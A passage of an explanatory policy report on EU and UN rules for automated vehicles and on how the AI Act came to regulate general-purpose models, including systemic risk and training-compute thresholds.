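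The approval authority must carry out or witness a minimum set of physical tests, where these fit the shuttle's operating conditions, and approval may not rest on simulation alone. On a track, the shuttle must stop for a pedestrian dummy and let a cyclist pass before it turns right, but it must not brake hard for a manhole lid or a small branch. Other tests take place in real traffic, for example at junctions and roundabouts. The authority chooses the combinations of speed, bend and obstacle, which makes it harder for the maker to tune the software to a known test. It also simulates faults in individual components to see how the shuttle reacts.

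The authority or its technical service also audits the manufacturer's organisation. The manufacturer needs a safety management system, a set of processes for handling safety from design until the last vehicle is scrapped. It must show that it tracks failures, trains its staff, controls its suppliers and can update vehicles already on the road. If the manufacturer passes, the authority issues a certificate valid for up to three years. The driving system cannot be approved without a valid certificate.

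In the documentation, the manufacturer states its acceptance criteria, describes its test results and their uncertainty, and declares that the system is free of unreasonable risk. Its argument must cover faults, such as a broken sensor, and cases where everything works as designed but the system still fails to detect a hazard, such as a pedestrian in fog. The authority makes spot checks to see whether the argument is "understandable and logical" and whether the manufacturer has built what it describes. The most sensitive analyses stay with the manufacturer, but the authority may inspect them there.

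This gives the maker a lot of influence over its own examination. The maker defines the operating conditions, the acceptance criteria and many of the scenarios, and it knows its software far better than any authority does. Two makers of similar shuttles could also choose criteria that are hard to compare. A fixed public test would make the results comparable, but makers could train their systems to pass it, and the same test would hardly suit both a campus shuttle and a motorway truck. The arrangement seems defensible if the authority has enough capable people to challenge the maker's argument. The regulation requires assessors to know the relevant safety standards, but it does not set a minimum number of spot checks or specify how thorough they must be.

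### Reporting after approval

The maker must keep collecting evidence once the shuttle carries passengers. Under the European Commission's rules, it must notify the authorities and the Commission without delay of any critical occurrence. This means a collision while the driving system is engaged in which someone needs medical help, an airbag deploys or the damage exceeds a certain threshold. Within a month, the maker must also report certain other problems that it needs to fix, such as the shuttle driving outside its operating conditions or failing to come to a safe stop.

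The maker then compares the fleet's record with the assessment made before approval in a yearly report. It has to show that it found no inconsistencies and that it dealt with any significant new safety problems. The data should give rates per hour or per kilometre, so that over the years the authority can check the death rate, which nobody could measure at the start. Less serious events give an earlier warning. If the shuttles in one city make twenty emergency stops a week for the same badly placed traffic sign, the maker and the authority can respond before anyone is hurt.

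### Valet parking in unlimited numbers

Since 2022, driverless vehicles have come to market under a small-series scheme, which exempts them from certain type-approval rules but limits each manufacturer to registering 1,500 vehicles of a type per year in the EU. When the Commission adopted the 2022 regulation, it planned to have requirements for unlimited series ready by July 2024. The requirements came in 2026 and cover only valet parking.

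Two acts were necessary to lift the limit on how many self-parking cars a manufacturer can sell, which still applies to the shuttle. Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481, in force since 24 March 2026, contains the technical requirements. In its recitals, the European Commission explains that parking systems are ready for large-scale production and that newer UN rules on steering and braking allow them to comply with the ordinary approval framework. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2026/1188* (2026), in force since 22 June 2026, then added valet parking to the list of requirements for vehicles produced in unlimited series.

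The parking rules are stricter than the road rules in that they require the car to avoid all collisions with people or obstacles that cut in, cross or stand in its path. This is realistic because the car may drive at most 30 km/h and will often drive much more slowly. At 10 km/h, with braking of 6 m/s², it needs only about 60 centimetres to stop once the brakes reach full force.

The authority, not the maker, sets the pass and fail criteria for the parking tests. But the maker specifies the "smallest relevant object", the smallest vulnerable road user that the car can detect and react to. In the tests, this object appears behind a bend or at the foot of a ramp, for instance. If a maker chose a standing five-year-old, the tests might not show whether the car also stops for a crawling toddler. An attentive authority could close this gap, since it can demand further scenarios and the 2022 regulation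 already calls for special attention to children and prams in car parks.

When a car depends on sensors in the garage, the 2026 rules make the manufacturer alone responsible for meeting the parking requirements, even if another company operates the system. The manufacturer will therefore want firm contracts with garage operators.

### The UN regulations of June 2026

The World Forum adopted UN Regulation No. 185 and a global technical regulation on automated driving on 24 June 2026. No. 185 is for countries that use type-approval and recognise each other's approvals. The global technical regulation falls under a separate agreement, which also suits countries with other systems, such as the United States. Both cover more than the three uses in the EU's 2022 regulation. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) notes that they also cover systems that let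 a driver look away on the motorway but may ask the driver to take over.

An automated vehicle must be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. *UN automated driving regulation* (Gardner, 2026) adds that the system must operate without unreasonable risk to occupants or other road users. The UN standard sounds higher than the EU definition, which refers only to "a manually driven vehicle". A shuttle that was only as safe as the average bus driver, with careless drivers included in that average, might meet the EU standard but not the UN one.

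How much higher the standard is depends on how manufacturers interpret it. Draft guidance in the *ADS guidance and interpretation document* from UNECE, the UN commission that hosts the World Forum, treats the careful driver as a general concept. Under the guidance, manufacturers should explain how they determine and apply the concept, taking national differences into account, and no approach is presumed better than another. One company might model an attentive driver's reaction time while another uses accident statistics that exclude crashes caused by alcohol, and they could arrive at quite different targets.

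The manufacturer uses a safety case to prove that it meets the standard. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes this as a structured, evidence-based argument that the vehicle is safe enough to enter the market, and notes that the draft did not prescribe a single pass-or-fail metric. For the shuttle, one claim might be that it handles right turns at least as safely as a careful driver. Simulations, track tests and data from real traffic would have to support that claim.

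According to the session reports in UNECE's *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026), the drafts rely more on the safety management system, the safety case and in-service monitoring than on strict pass/fail tests. The EU's 2022 regulation already contains all these elements but gives more weight to prescribed scenarios and values.

The quality of an approval will therefore depend heavily on the authority that assesses the safety case. UNECE's *ADS* (2026) records that in January 2026 Switzerland asked whether the draft's competence requirements for approval authorities also apply to countries that only receive vehicles approved elsewhere. The British representative answered that they apply only to the authority that grants the approval. A country could thus have to recognise an approval without having anyone able to examine the safety case behind it. This is normal for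 parts such as headlamps, but assessing a safety case requires much more judgment.

Experts were still discussing the definition of "other road user" a month before the vote. An expert from Sentient Futures proposed including animals, and UNECE reports that some experts asked whether vehicles would then have to respond to insects. They agreed to continue discussing it in July. The draft already listed animals among the things a system may have to react to, so the dispute was mainly about whether harm to animals counts as a risk in its own right.

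The official notice of Regulation No. 185 from the United Nations (2026) is dated 30 July 2026 and gives the parties six months to object. The regulation will enter into force around 30 January 2027 unless more than one-fifth of them object. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* and Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) gave a wait of roughly one month, which is wrong for this regulation. The global technical regulation does not itself create approvals, so the parties have to turn it into national rules. China is already preparing a national regulation that builds on the draft and adds more detailed provisions.

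In the EU, a UN regulation can serve as a requirement for type-approval or as an alternative to EU rules. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Decision* (2026), which recommended that the EU support both texts, describes publication in the Official Journal as completing the transposition. But publication alone probably won't allow unlimited numbers of shuttles onto the market, because No. 185 would presumably also need an entry in the list for unlimited series, as with driver assistance and valet parking.

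The Commission will then have to decide how No. 185 relates to its own 2022 regulation. If both remained available for the same vehicles, a maker could choose to show either that its vehicle is no worse than "a manually driven vehicle" or that it matches a careful driver, and might pick whichever was easier to prove. It would make more sense to align the EU definition with the UN standard first.

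### Have the AI Act's requirements reached vehicle law?

In 2026, the European Commission adopted an implementing regulation on valet parking and then a delegated regulation. Neither mentions the AI Act in its recitals. The duty to take the Act's requirements into account did not yet apply when the Commission adopted them. The Commission's explanatory memorandum of 1 June on the UN texts does not mention the Act either. It justifies supporting the texts on grounds of safety, trade and the competitiveness of the car industry.

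In substance, the 2022 regulation already covers most of the same subjects, although it is older than the Act:

| Requirement in the AI Act | Closest counterpart in the 2022 regulation |
|---|---|
| Risk management (Article 9) | Safety management system and hazard analysis |
| Data governance (Article 10) | Rules on data used in simulations; a duty to document data processing if the system keeps learning |
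| Technical documentation (Article 11) | Documentation package, kept for at least ten years after production ends |
| Record-keeping (Article 12) | Automatic recording of collisions, failures, emergency manoeuvres and other events |
| Information for deployers (Article 13) | Operating manual for owners, transport operators and authorities |
| Human oversight (Article 14) | A way for passengers to request a stop; an on-board or remote operator if the safety concept includes one |
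| Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity (Article 15) | Driving requirements and tests; UN Regulation No. 155 on cybersecurity |

The biggest gap is data governance. The 2022 regulation has no general rule on the data a maker uses to train its perception software. It requires the system to detect and respond to wheelchair users, but the minimum tests use cars, motorcycles, cyclists and pedestrians, not wheelchair users. A maker whose training images contain hardly any wheelchair users might therefore pass, unless the authority adds a test of its own.

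For situations that the authority actually tests, good tests arguably make rules on training data unnecessary, because what counts is whether the shuttle stops. But no test programme can cover every combination of people, clothing, light and weather. For the untested combinations, examining the training data could reveal a weakness that would otherwise show up only in an accident.

The two laws also differ on human oversight. Under the AI Act, people must be able to monitor a high-risk system and intervene. Under vehicle law, the remote operator may ask the shuttle to stop, or may confirm a manoeuvre it proposes while stationary, but may not drive it. This seems sensible for a vehicle that has to react within half a second, since a person many kilometres away could hardly brake in time. When the Commission takes Article 14 "into account", it could reasonably conclude that little needs to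 change, though that conclusion would be harder to defend for Article 10.

### Recall, withdrawal of approval and fines

If the shuttle turns out to be dangerous, the authority can act first on the manufacturer's safety management certificate. Under the European Commission's regulation, it must withdraw the certificate if it discovers major failures to comply that the manufacturer does not address immediately. The manufacturer can then also lose the approval of the driving system if the conditions for that approval are no longer met. Without it, the manufacturer could not sell more shuttles of that type.

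Shuttles that already carry passengers need a separate measure. The framework regulation on type-approval requires the manufacturer to correct vehicles that do not comply or that pose a serious risk, and to withdraw or recall them where appropriate. If it fails to act, national authorities can order these steps, and the Commission can order them for the whole EU. The manufacturer might be able to correct driving software with an overnight update, but if the update changes how the shuttle drives, the authority may have to assess it first.

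Member States set their own penalties for breaches of the framework regulation. The Commission can also impose fines of up to €30,000 per non-compliant vehicle, or €45 million for 1,500 shuttles, but not on top of a national penalty for the same infringement.

An infringement may be difficult to prove from accident figures. Suppose the maker adopted the criterion of 10^-7 deaths per hour, and two people die in the fleet's first year of 6 million hours. This is more than three times the expected number, but even a fleet that exactly meets the criterion has a 12% chance of two or more deaths in that many hours. The authority would have a much stronger case if it could trace both deaths to the same fault, such as software that misjudges the speed of cyclists.

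## How general-purpose models were added to the Act, 2021 to 2024

The Commission's 2021 proposal had no rules for general-purpose models. According to the European Parliament's guide, it distinguished unacceptable, high and limited risk. It sorted AI systems into these groups largely by what their makers intended them to do. From 2022 to the end of 2023, the Council and the Parliament looked for a way to regulate AI intended for almost any use.

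### Why "intended purpose" did not fit

The Council of the EU's working paper of 25 September 2023, *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), sets the Commission's wording beside the other institutions' versions. Under the Commission's Article 9, the provider of a high-risk system had to evaluate the risks of using it "in accordance with its intended purpose" and of reasonably foreseeable misuse. This requirement works for the shuttle, whose purpose is to carry passengers around a railway station, because its maker can list the cyclists, parked vans and snow it will meet there.

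A language model has no single intended purpose. One customer may use it to sort job applications, which is a high-risk use under Annex III, and another to write birthday poems. If the developer declares that the purpose is "producing text", the model is not high-risk, and the recruitment firm is responsible for a system whose training data it has never seen. If every possible use counts as intended, the developer has to assess the model for recruitment, exam marking and credit decisions, on behalf of customers it does not know.

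Neither solution is attractive. The recruitment firm can't examine how the model was developed, and the developer can't examine how the firm uses it. Much of the later negotiation was about how to divide the work between them.

### The Council's general approach of December 2022

The Council of the EU (2022) discussed a draft title on "general purpose AI systems" in May 2022, under the French presidency and before most people had heard of large language models. The draft defined them as systems that perform "generally applicable functions" such as speech recognition, translation or question answering. A program that only transcribes speech might have qualified, but the final Act's definition covers only models that can handle a wide range of distinct tasks.

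The member states adopted their negotiating position, called the general approach, on 6 December 2022. The Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022) would have required general-purpose systems that might be used as high-risk AI, or as a component of it, to meet the high-risk requirements. These requirements would apply only once the Commission had adapted them in an implementing act, due within 18 months of the Act's entry into force. The Council's reasons were that the requirements had to suit the technology and its value chain, and that an implementing act would let the member states "keep the final say".

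For general-purpose systems, the text replaced "intended purpose" with possible use as high-risk AI. A provider could avoid all these duties if it excluded every high-risk use in its instructions and did so in good faith. The exclusion did not count if the provider had sufficient reason to expect misuse, so the developer of a popular language model would have struggled to rely on it.

BusinessEurope, an employers' federation, objected that broad regulation of general-purpose AI "defies the logic of the risk-based approach". The objection has some force, since the Council's text attached duties to a system before anyone had chosen a risky use for it. But it leaves open how the recruitment firm would manage without the developer's help. The final Act kept the Council's answer to that problem, a duty on developers to give information to the companies that build on their work, but dropped the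 plan to adapt the high-risk requirements by implementing act.

Carey credits the release of ChatGPT with turning the negotiations towards models. ChatGPT can explain why the legislators moved from systems to models, but they were already discussing general-purpose AI before its release. The member states' ambassadors agreed the Council's text, which covered general-purpose AI systems, on 18 November 2022, and OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November.

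### Parliament's foundation-model duties of June 2023

The Parliament adopted its position on 14 June 2023 by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions, according to SCL's *European Parliament adopts AI Act with overwhelming majority* (2023). It wanted to regulate "foundation models", meaning models trained on broad data at scale and adaptable to many tasks. Pinsent Masons' *MEPs’ EU AI Act proposals focus on ‘foundation models’* reports that members justified this by the models' growing importance to the applications that others build on them.

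The new Article 28b, in the European Union's published text of the amendments, covered every foundation model, including free open-source ones. Before release, the developer had to:

- identify and reduce reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment, democracy and the rule of law, and document those it could not mitigate;
- check its data sources for suitability and bias;
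- achieve "appropriate" levels of qualities such as predictability, safety and corrigibility (roughly, how readily people can correct the model), using methods such as evaluation with independent experts;
- write documentation for companies that build on the model;
- run a quality management system and register the model in an EU database.

Developers of generative AI also had to publish a summary of their use of copyrighted training data.

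The Parliament thus solved the problem of purpose by attaching duties to the model itself, however it was later used. But a university group with a small open-source model would have had the same duties as OpenAI. The final Act still regulated models directly and kept the duties to document them and summarise their training content. It limited the duty to assess and mitigate risks to models with systemic risk, and dropped the requirements for developers to register their models and have a quality management system.

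### The tiered plan of October 2023

The Parliament, the Council and the Commission then negotiated in closed meetings called trilogues. The Spanish government held the Council's rotating presidency and drafted its compromises. In the September paper, it still listed foundation models among the issues to settle later.

The Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), dated 17 October, set out a plan for foundation models. All developers would have to document and evaluate their models and inform the companies that build on them. Developers of "very capable" models would also have to assess and mitigate risks, including "possible systemic risks". Before release, outside experts vetted by a new AI Office would "red-team" these models (attack them to find weaknesses), and the developers would send the Office the results. After release,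 independent auditors would check the developers' compliance.

The plan put similar duties on general-purpose systems with many users. The provisional thresholds were 10,000 registered business users or 45 million registered end users. A popular chatbot could therefore have had to undergo red-teaming even if it was built on a mediocre model.

The presidency chose training compute to identify very capable models because tools to predict and measure their capabilities did not yet exist. It acknowledged that this proxy was based on recent research that covered only language models, and wanted the Commission to be able to adapt it. Understanding of systemic risks was also "still evolving", so developers were to work out best practices together and write them into a voluntary code of conduct, which the Commission would endorse.

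### The French, German and Italian paper

Several member states, including France and Germany, opposed the tiers, according to Agence Europe's *AI Act’, co-legislators attempt to reach agreement on foundation models*. On 10 November the Parliament's negotiators ended a meeting early over the issue. Kai Zenner, adviser to a German member of the Parliament, told IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, that when he left the room he would have put the Act's chances at "maybe 0% or 10%".

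On 18 November France, Germany and Italy circulated a joint paper, as Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on AI* reports. They proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct" for foundation models, as quoted in Inquirer Technology's *Germany, France, Italy reach pact on future AI regulation* (2023). The Decoder's *France, Germany and Italy join forces to propose unified AI regulation* explains that the rules would be voluntary but binding on companies that signed up, with no sanctions at first. Developers would also have to publish model cards, which are short descriptions of a model.

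The three governments argued that the risks come from how people apply AI systems and not from "the technology itself", TechInformed reports. They also opposed "un-tested norms". According to Fortune (2023), under their approach the Act would have covered the application ChatGPT in high-risk uses, but not GPT-4, the model behind it.

Their principle follows the logic of the 2021 proposal, but some risks are much easier to deal with at the source, even though a model harms nobody until someone uses it. If a thousand companies build on a model that can explain how to make a nerve agent, each would have to discover and block this itself, and most couldn't retrain the model. The complaint about untested norms seems stronger, since nobody had tried rules of this kind before.

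### From the November draft to the December agreement

Agence Europe's *AI Act’, European co-legislators still looking for solutions to break deadlock* reports that negotiators met again on 27 November and made no progress on foundation models. On 28 November the presidency sent the member states a full draft, the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023). It was the first of these Council texts to contain most of what is now Chapter V.

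The draft put models in their own title, separate from high-risk systems. In the covering note, the presidency called the duties "very limited". All developers would have to evaluate and document their models, inform downstream companies, respect copyright, summarise their training content and make AI-generated output detectable. Developers of models with systemic risk would also have to assess and mitigate those risks, report serious incidents, ensure cybersecurity and help draw up codes of practice. The draft left the codes to identify the types of systemic risk and the procedures for managing them. It dropped the red-teaming by vetted outsiders and the regular independent audits that had been in the October plan.

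The presidency also proposed that the AI Office, hosted within the Commission, should enforce the rules on models, while national authorities continued to supervise AI systems. In October it had argued that the models were so complex that expertise needed to be centralised, and that the Commission already had staff and structures in place. The October plan would have allowed levies on developers to fund additional staff, but the final Act contains no such levy.

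The ambassadors approved a revised mandate on 1 December, according to Agence Europe's *Member States approve Presidency of EU Council’s revised negotiating mandate*. The last trilogue began on 6 December, and the negotiators reached a political agreement on 8 December. The final Act follows the November draft in its structure but differs on several points:

| | Draft of 28 November 2023 | Final Act |
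|---|---|---|
| Compute presumption | Above 10^26 operations | Above 10^25 operations |
| 10,000 business users | Enough to presume a significant market impact and classify the model | One criterion when the Commission designates a model |
| Changing the thresholds | Implementing act | Delegated act |
| Duty to evaluate the model | All general-purpose models | Models with systemic risk |
| Marking AI-generated output | Providers of models | Providers of systems |
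| Following an approved code | Presumption of conformity | A way to show compliance, without that presumption |

The Parliament did fairly well in these last days. The lower compute threshold covers more models, and the Parliament gained a veto over changes to it. Developers of less capable models also benefited, since they no longer had to evaluate those models.

The three-country paper had less visible influence on the Act than one might expect. The legislators rejected its main demand, that the Act itself contain no binding rules for foundation models. The Act made codes a way to comply with binding duties instead of a substitute for them. The developers' duties applied for a year, from August 2025, before the Commission could impose fines. This resembles the paper's call for no initial sanctions, but may be a coincidence.

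### Where "systemic risk" came from

In finance, systemic risk is the risk that failures will spread. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (Hacker, Kasirzadeh and Edwards, 2025) traces the concept's entry into policy to the 1990 Lamfalussy report, on schemes in which banks in different countries offset payments against each other. If one bank in such a scheme cannot pay, others that were counting on its money may fail too. After the 2008 crisis, the EU set up the European Systemic Risk Board through a 2010 regulation, which defines systemic risk as a risk of disruption in the financial system that could have "serious negative consequences for the internal market and the real economy".

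In 2003 the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, had already widened the idea of systemic risk to cover systems on which society depends, such as health and transport. It gave car accidents as its example of a risk with only an isolated impact on society.

The Digital Services Act, the EU's 2022 law on online platforms, brought the term "systemic risk" into digital regulation. It obliges platforms and search engines with at least 45 million users in the EU to assess and mitigate systemic risks. The law does not define these risks, as Carey points out, but it lists four categories, which Hacker and colleagues summarise as illegal content, harm to fundamental rights, harm to civic discourse and elections, and harm to minors and well-being.

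The negotiators of the AI Act clearly had the platform law in mind. The October plan used that law's figure of 45 million users and modelled its vetted red-teamers on the law's "trusted flaggers", organisations whose reports of illegal content get priority. Under a recital in the November draft, a model built into a very large platform was presumed to meet the AI Act's corresponding duties unless significant risks emerged that the platform law did not cover. The Commission also supervises the largest platforms, so central supervision of models had a precedent.

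The wording of the definition may come from two sources. In the November draft, systemic risk had "the potential to cause serious negative impact on products, capital and services", which sounds like the financial definition. The final text refers to "actual or reasonably foreseeable negative effects", which is closer to the platform law. This is only a guess from the wording, because none of the negotiating papers gives a source for either phrase.

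The definitions of systemic risk differ more in where the risk comes from than in their wording. In finance, it comes from the links between institutions, each of which may look sound by itself. Under the platform law, it comes from how a very large service works and how people use it. The AI Act ties it to the capabilities of the most advanced models. If ten banks used the same model to assess loans and all wrongly rejected the same group of customers, a finance expert would recognise a systemic problem, because the banks share one point of failure. But if an older, weaker model would make the same mistake, the risk is arguably not "specific" to high-impact capabilities, and so not systemic under the Act.

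Hacker and colleagues consider the Act's definition of systemic risk too narrow. They argue that it may leave out large-scale discrimination and false output, that research on finance has focused on interactions for decades, and that the platform law identifies systemic risk better. Carey says the Act's concept is in another respect broader than the financial one, because financial systemic risk arises inside the financial system, while the Act also covers harm from a model's contact with society, such as damage to elections. He adds that financial systemic risk is well documented, while the risks from models remain speculative.

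Both criticisms seem right, but looking at capabilities has a practical justification. An authority can examine a model before or soon after release, whereas links between banks and their shared model appear only once the banks use it. The final definition also keeps part of the financial idea by requiring that the risk can spread at scale across the value chain, a condition missing from the November draft.

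### Did anyone propose a numeric limit, a licence or prior approval?

None of these negotiating texts set a numeric limit on the risk from a general-purpose model. The numbers they did contain, such as 10^26 operations, 10,000 business users and 45 million end users, determined which models or systems would have further duties.

The Council of the EU's general approach came closest. It would have adapted the high-risk requirements for general-purpose systems, including the rules that remaining risk be "judged acceptable" and that systems be tested against "preliminarily defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds". A developer might have had to show, for instance, that its model gives dangerous medical advice in fewer than one in 100,000 answers. But the text contained no figure, and the provider would have checked its own compliance through internal control.

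The texts did not require a licence or prior approval for models either. Under the Parliament's Article 28b, a developer had to comply and register before release, but nobody had to approve the registration. The October plan went furthest towards outside control. It included red-teaming before release, with the results sent to the AI Office, but the developer did not need the Office's permission to release the model. The Office could take corrective action after an investigation and, as a last resort, suspend a model. In the November draft, the developer only had to notify the Commission within two weeks of its model meeting the criteria for systemic risk.

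In the same October paper, the Council of the EU considered requiring companies to get an authority's approval before testing certain high-risk systems in real-world conditions, with approval assumed if the authority did not respond within 45 days. Nobody proposed a similar rule in writing for the release of models, though someone may have suggested it in a closed meeting.

### Late compromise or deliberate design?

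On one reading, the chapter on models is a hasty compromise that companies weakened. Fortune links the German position to Aleph Alpha, a German developer with funding from SAP and Bosch, and the French position to Mistral, where Cédric O, a co-founder and former French digital minister, was leading the lobbying. Negotiators were also under time pressure. Tech Policy Press noted that Belgium would soon take over the Council presidency and that voters would elect a new Parliament in mid-2024, so a delay could have stopped the whole Act from passing. The best evidence for this reading is that outside red-teaming and regular audits disappeared from the drafts between 17 October and 28 November, while France and Germany were resisting the tiers.

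On the other reading, the legislators deliberately chose flexible rules because nobody could yet measure the technology. The October plan supports this, since the presidency gave exactly that reason for the compute threshold and a similar one for the code of conduct. The presidency also proposed the threshold, the code and the AI Office a month before the three-country paper. The December result also fits, because a legislature that had simply given in to the companies would probably not have lowered the compute threshold by a factor of ten.

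The presidency consulted the member states about the October plan from 4 to 12 October and may already have softened it, so the plan is not a fully neutral baseline. Even so, the two readings seem to explain different parts of the chapter. Political pressure probably explains much of the loss of outside checks, and the measurement problem probably explains the reliance on compute and codes of practice.

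Lobbying is a weak explanation for the missing numeric limit. The Parliament's text of June 2023 was the strictest on models and had no such limit, so the companies had none to remove. The negotiators also had no obvious figure to propose, because in 2023 they had no record of harm from language models comparable to the accident data behind the shuttle's indicative limit.

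## Choosing models by training compute

Training compute, the Act's main criterion for systemic risk, is the number of floating-point operations (roughly, additions and multiplications) used to train a model.

### The two routes in Article 51

*Article 51* in the European Commission's online text classifies a general-purpose model as having systemic risk if it has "high impact capabilities", which match or exceed those of the most advanced models, or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. A model is presumed to have high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The Digital Omnibus did not change these rules.

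The article also mentions "indicators and benchmarks", so the Commission could define a direct test of capabilities. This seems unlikely soon. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) describes an internal Commission note that put the systemic-risk criteria among the "de-prioritised" items. For now, compute is the only criterion that obliges a provider to report its model.

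### What counts as a general-purpose model

Under the Act, only a general-purpose model can have systemic risk. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) also use training compute to identify general-purpose models. A model normally qualifies if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video. That much compute is typical for a commercial model with a billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). The draft guidelines set the threshold at 10^22, according to the law firm DLA Piper. The Commission raised it after deciding that some of its example models, which universities and non-profits had trained purely for research, were unrepresentative.

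The criterion is only indicative. A model that can only transcribe speech is not general-purpose, even if it was trained with 10^24 operations, and neither is one that can only play chess or predict the weather.

Providers of free and open-source models do not have to write the usual technical documentation, but they lose this exemption if the model has systemic risk. The Commission's guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission will base its enforcement on them, so a provider that ignores the guidelines takes a considerable risk.

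### Estimating the compute

The European Commission accepts a simple approximation for some large language models that use the transformer architecture and are "dense", meaning that they use all their parameters at every step:

compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Tokens are the words or parts of words that the model reads during training. The factor of six arises because the model needs about two operations per parameter to process a token, and about four more to work out how each parameter should change. Meta published the necessary figures for two dense models it released in 2024:

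| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Estimated operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 70 billion | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10^24 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10^25 |

The smaller model is below the threshold and would have needed almost 24 trillion training tokens to reach it. The larger model is at nearly four times the threshold. Meta has until 2 August 2027 to comply because the larger model came out before August 2025, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*.

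A developer can instead estimate training compute by multiplying the number of chips by the training time, the chips' peak speed and the share of that speed used. The Commission's example assumes an H100 chip, which performs up to 989 trillion operations per second, running at half its peak. At that rate, 10,000 chips pass 10^25 operations in a little over 23 days. The research group Epoch AI estimates that training xAI's 2025 model Grok-3 took 4.6 × 10^26 operations, which would take the same chips almost three years.

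Estimates may be off by up to 30%. A developer may therefore calculate 8 × 10^24 in good faith when the true figure is just above the threshold. The developer must keep monitoring its compute during and after training, and notify the Commission if the total is higher than planned.

### Which operations count

All compute that contributes to the model's capabilities generally counts, including compute used for fine-tuning and for generating synthetic training data. If a developer has a model write 100 sample answers and trains on the best ten, the compute for all 100 counts. Compute used for safety tests does not count, nor does compute used for failed experiments that only informed the researchers.

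The most important exclusion applies to distillation, in which a small model learns from the output of a larger "parent" model. The compute used to train the parent does not count. Suppose a developer trains a model with 30 billion parameters on ten trillion tokens, which takes 1.8 × 10^24 operations. If a parent with a trillion parameters generated one trillion of those tokens, at about two operations per parameter per token, generating them adds 2 × 10^24. The total is 3.8 × 10^24, well below the 10^25 threshold, even if training the parent took 10^26.

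The rule on synthetic data limits this loophole somewhat. If the parent model had generated all ten trillion tokens, that alone would have taken 2 × 10^25 operations and put the small model above the threshold. But the compute used to generate synthetic data doesn't count if the data are publicly accessible, so a developer could stay below the threshold by publishing them.

DLA Piper reads the guidelines differently and tells companies to include the original model's compute when they distil it. The Commission's list of exclusions plainly contradicts this. A better argument supports a similar result, at least when one company makes both models. The guidelines treat whatever a provider does after a large pre-training run (the main training on a mass of data) as development of the same model, so the Commission could perhaps regard the distilled model as a version of the original. That would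 be hard to justify if the distilled model had a large pre-training run of its own.

### Notification and rebuttal

Under *Article 52* in the European Commission's online text, the provider must notify the Commission within two weeks after the model meets the condition, or after it becomes known that the model will meet it. Companies reserve chips long before they use them, so the Commission expects an estimate before the large pre-training run begins. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, similarly proposed notification when the developer commits resources to that run. The provider gives its estimate to two significant figures and explains how it made it. The provider can continue without an answer because, unlike the shuttle's maker, it is not applying for permission.

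With the notification, the provider can argue that its model "exceptionally" presents no systemic risk. The most promising argument is that the model is less capable than the most advanced models, which the provider can support with evidence such as benchmark results or forecasts. Safety measures don't help, because the European Commission considers them a way of reducing a risk that still exists. This applies, for example, to training a model to refuse questions about chemical weapons. The additional duties apply while the Commission decides. If it accepts the arguments, the duties end when it informs the provider. The provider must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially.

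The provider of a model that only just exceeds 10^25 operations in late 2026 should have a fairly good case against its classification as a systemic-risk model, because the Commission does not treat "most advanced" as a fixed level and considers how far a model exceeds the threshold. But the Act allows providers to make this case only "with" their notification. A provider whose model was among the best in 2025 and is mediocre by 2027 has no express right to make it later. This may be an oversight, since providers of models that the Commission has designated can request reassessment. Nothing seems to prevent the Commission from reassessing such a model on its own initiative.

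### Designation under Annex XIII

The Commission can also designate a model that falls below the compute threshold, either on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel of independent experts. Annex XIII lists seven criteria. The first four, as reproduced in Prighter's *Annex XIII*, are the number of parameters, the quality or size of the data set, the training compute, and the kinds of input and output. The other three, as given on artificialintelligenceact.eu, are benchmarks and other evaluations of capabilities (including autonomy and access to tools), the impact on the EU market, and the number of registered end users.

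Under the annex, a model is presumed to have a high market impact once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it. This alone does not make a popular but mediocre model a systemic-risk model, because Recital 111 calls for an overall assessment of the criteria. The provider can request reassessment no earlier than six months after the designation decision, and must give new reasons.

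If a provider doesn't report a model above the threshold, the Commission can still designate it. The additional duties then apply from when the model met the condition, not from the Commission's decision, and the provider may be fined for failing to report.

### Models that another company modifies

Thousands of companies adapt models that others trained. Under the European Commission's guidelines, such a company becomes the provider of the modified model only if its changes significantly affect the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The indicative threshold is a modification that uses more than a third of the original model's training compute.

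For Llama 3.1 405B, a third of the training compute is about 1.3 × 10^25 operations. A company could use 1.2 × 10^25 operations to modify it without becoming a provider under this test, even though that is more than enough to train from scratch a model presumed to have systemic risk. For Llama 3 70B, a third is 2.1 × 10^24. A company that added 4 × 10^24 would become a provider, and it would presumably also have to notify the Commission because the total would be 1.03 × 10^25.

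If the company doesn't know the original compute of a model with systemic risk and can't estimate it, the limit falls to a third of 10^25, or 3.3 × 10^24. Companies that want to modify a model heavily therefore have a reason to ask its developer how much compute was used to train it.

The test is convenient but can miss dangerous changes. DLA Piper has seen institutions fine-tune open models with modest data and far less than a third of the compute, and quickly change what the models could do. Training a model to stop refusing dangerous requests could be one such change. Because the test is only indicative, the Commission could still treat the company as a provider, but it would first have to find out about the change.

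### How many models are above the line?

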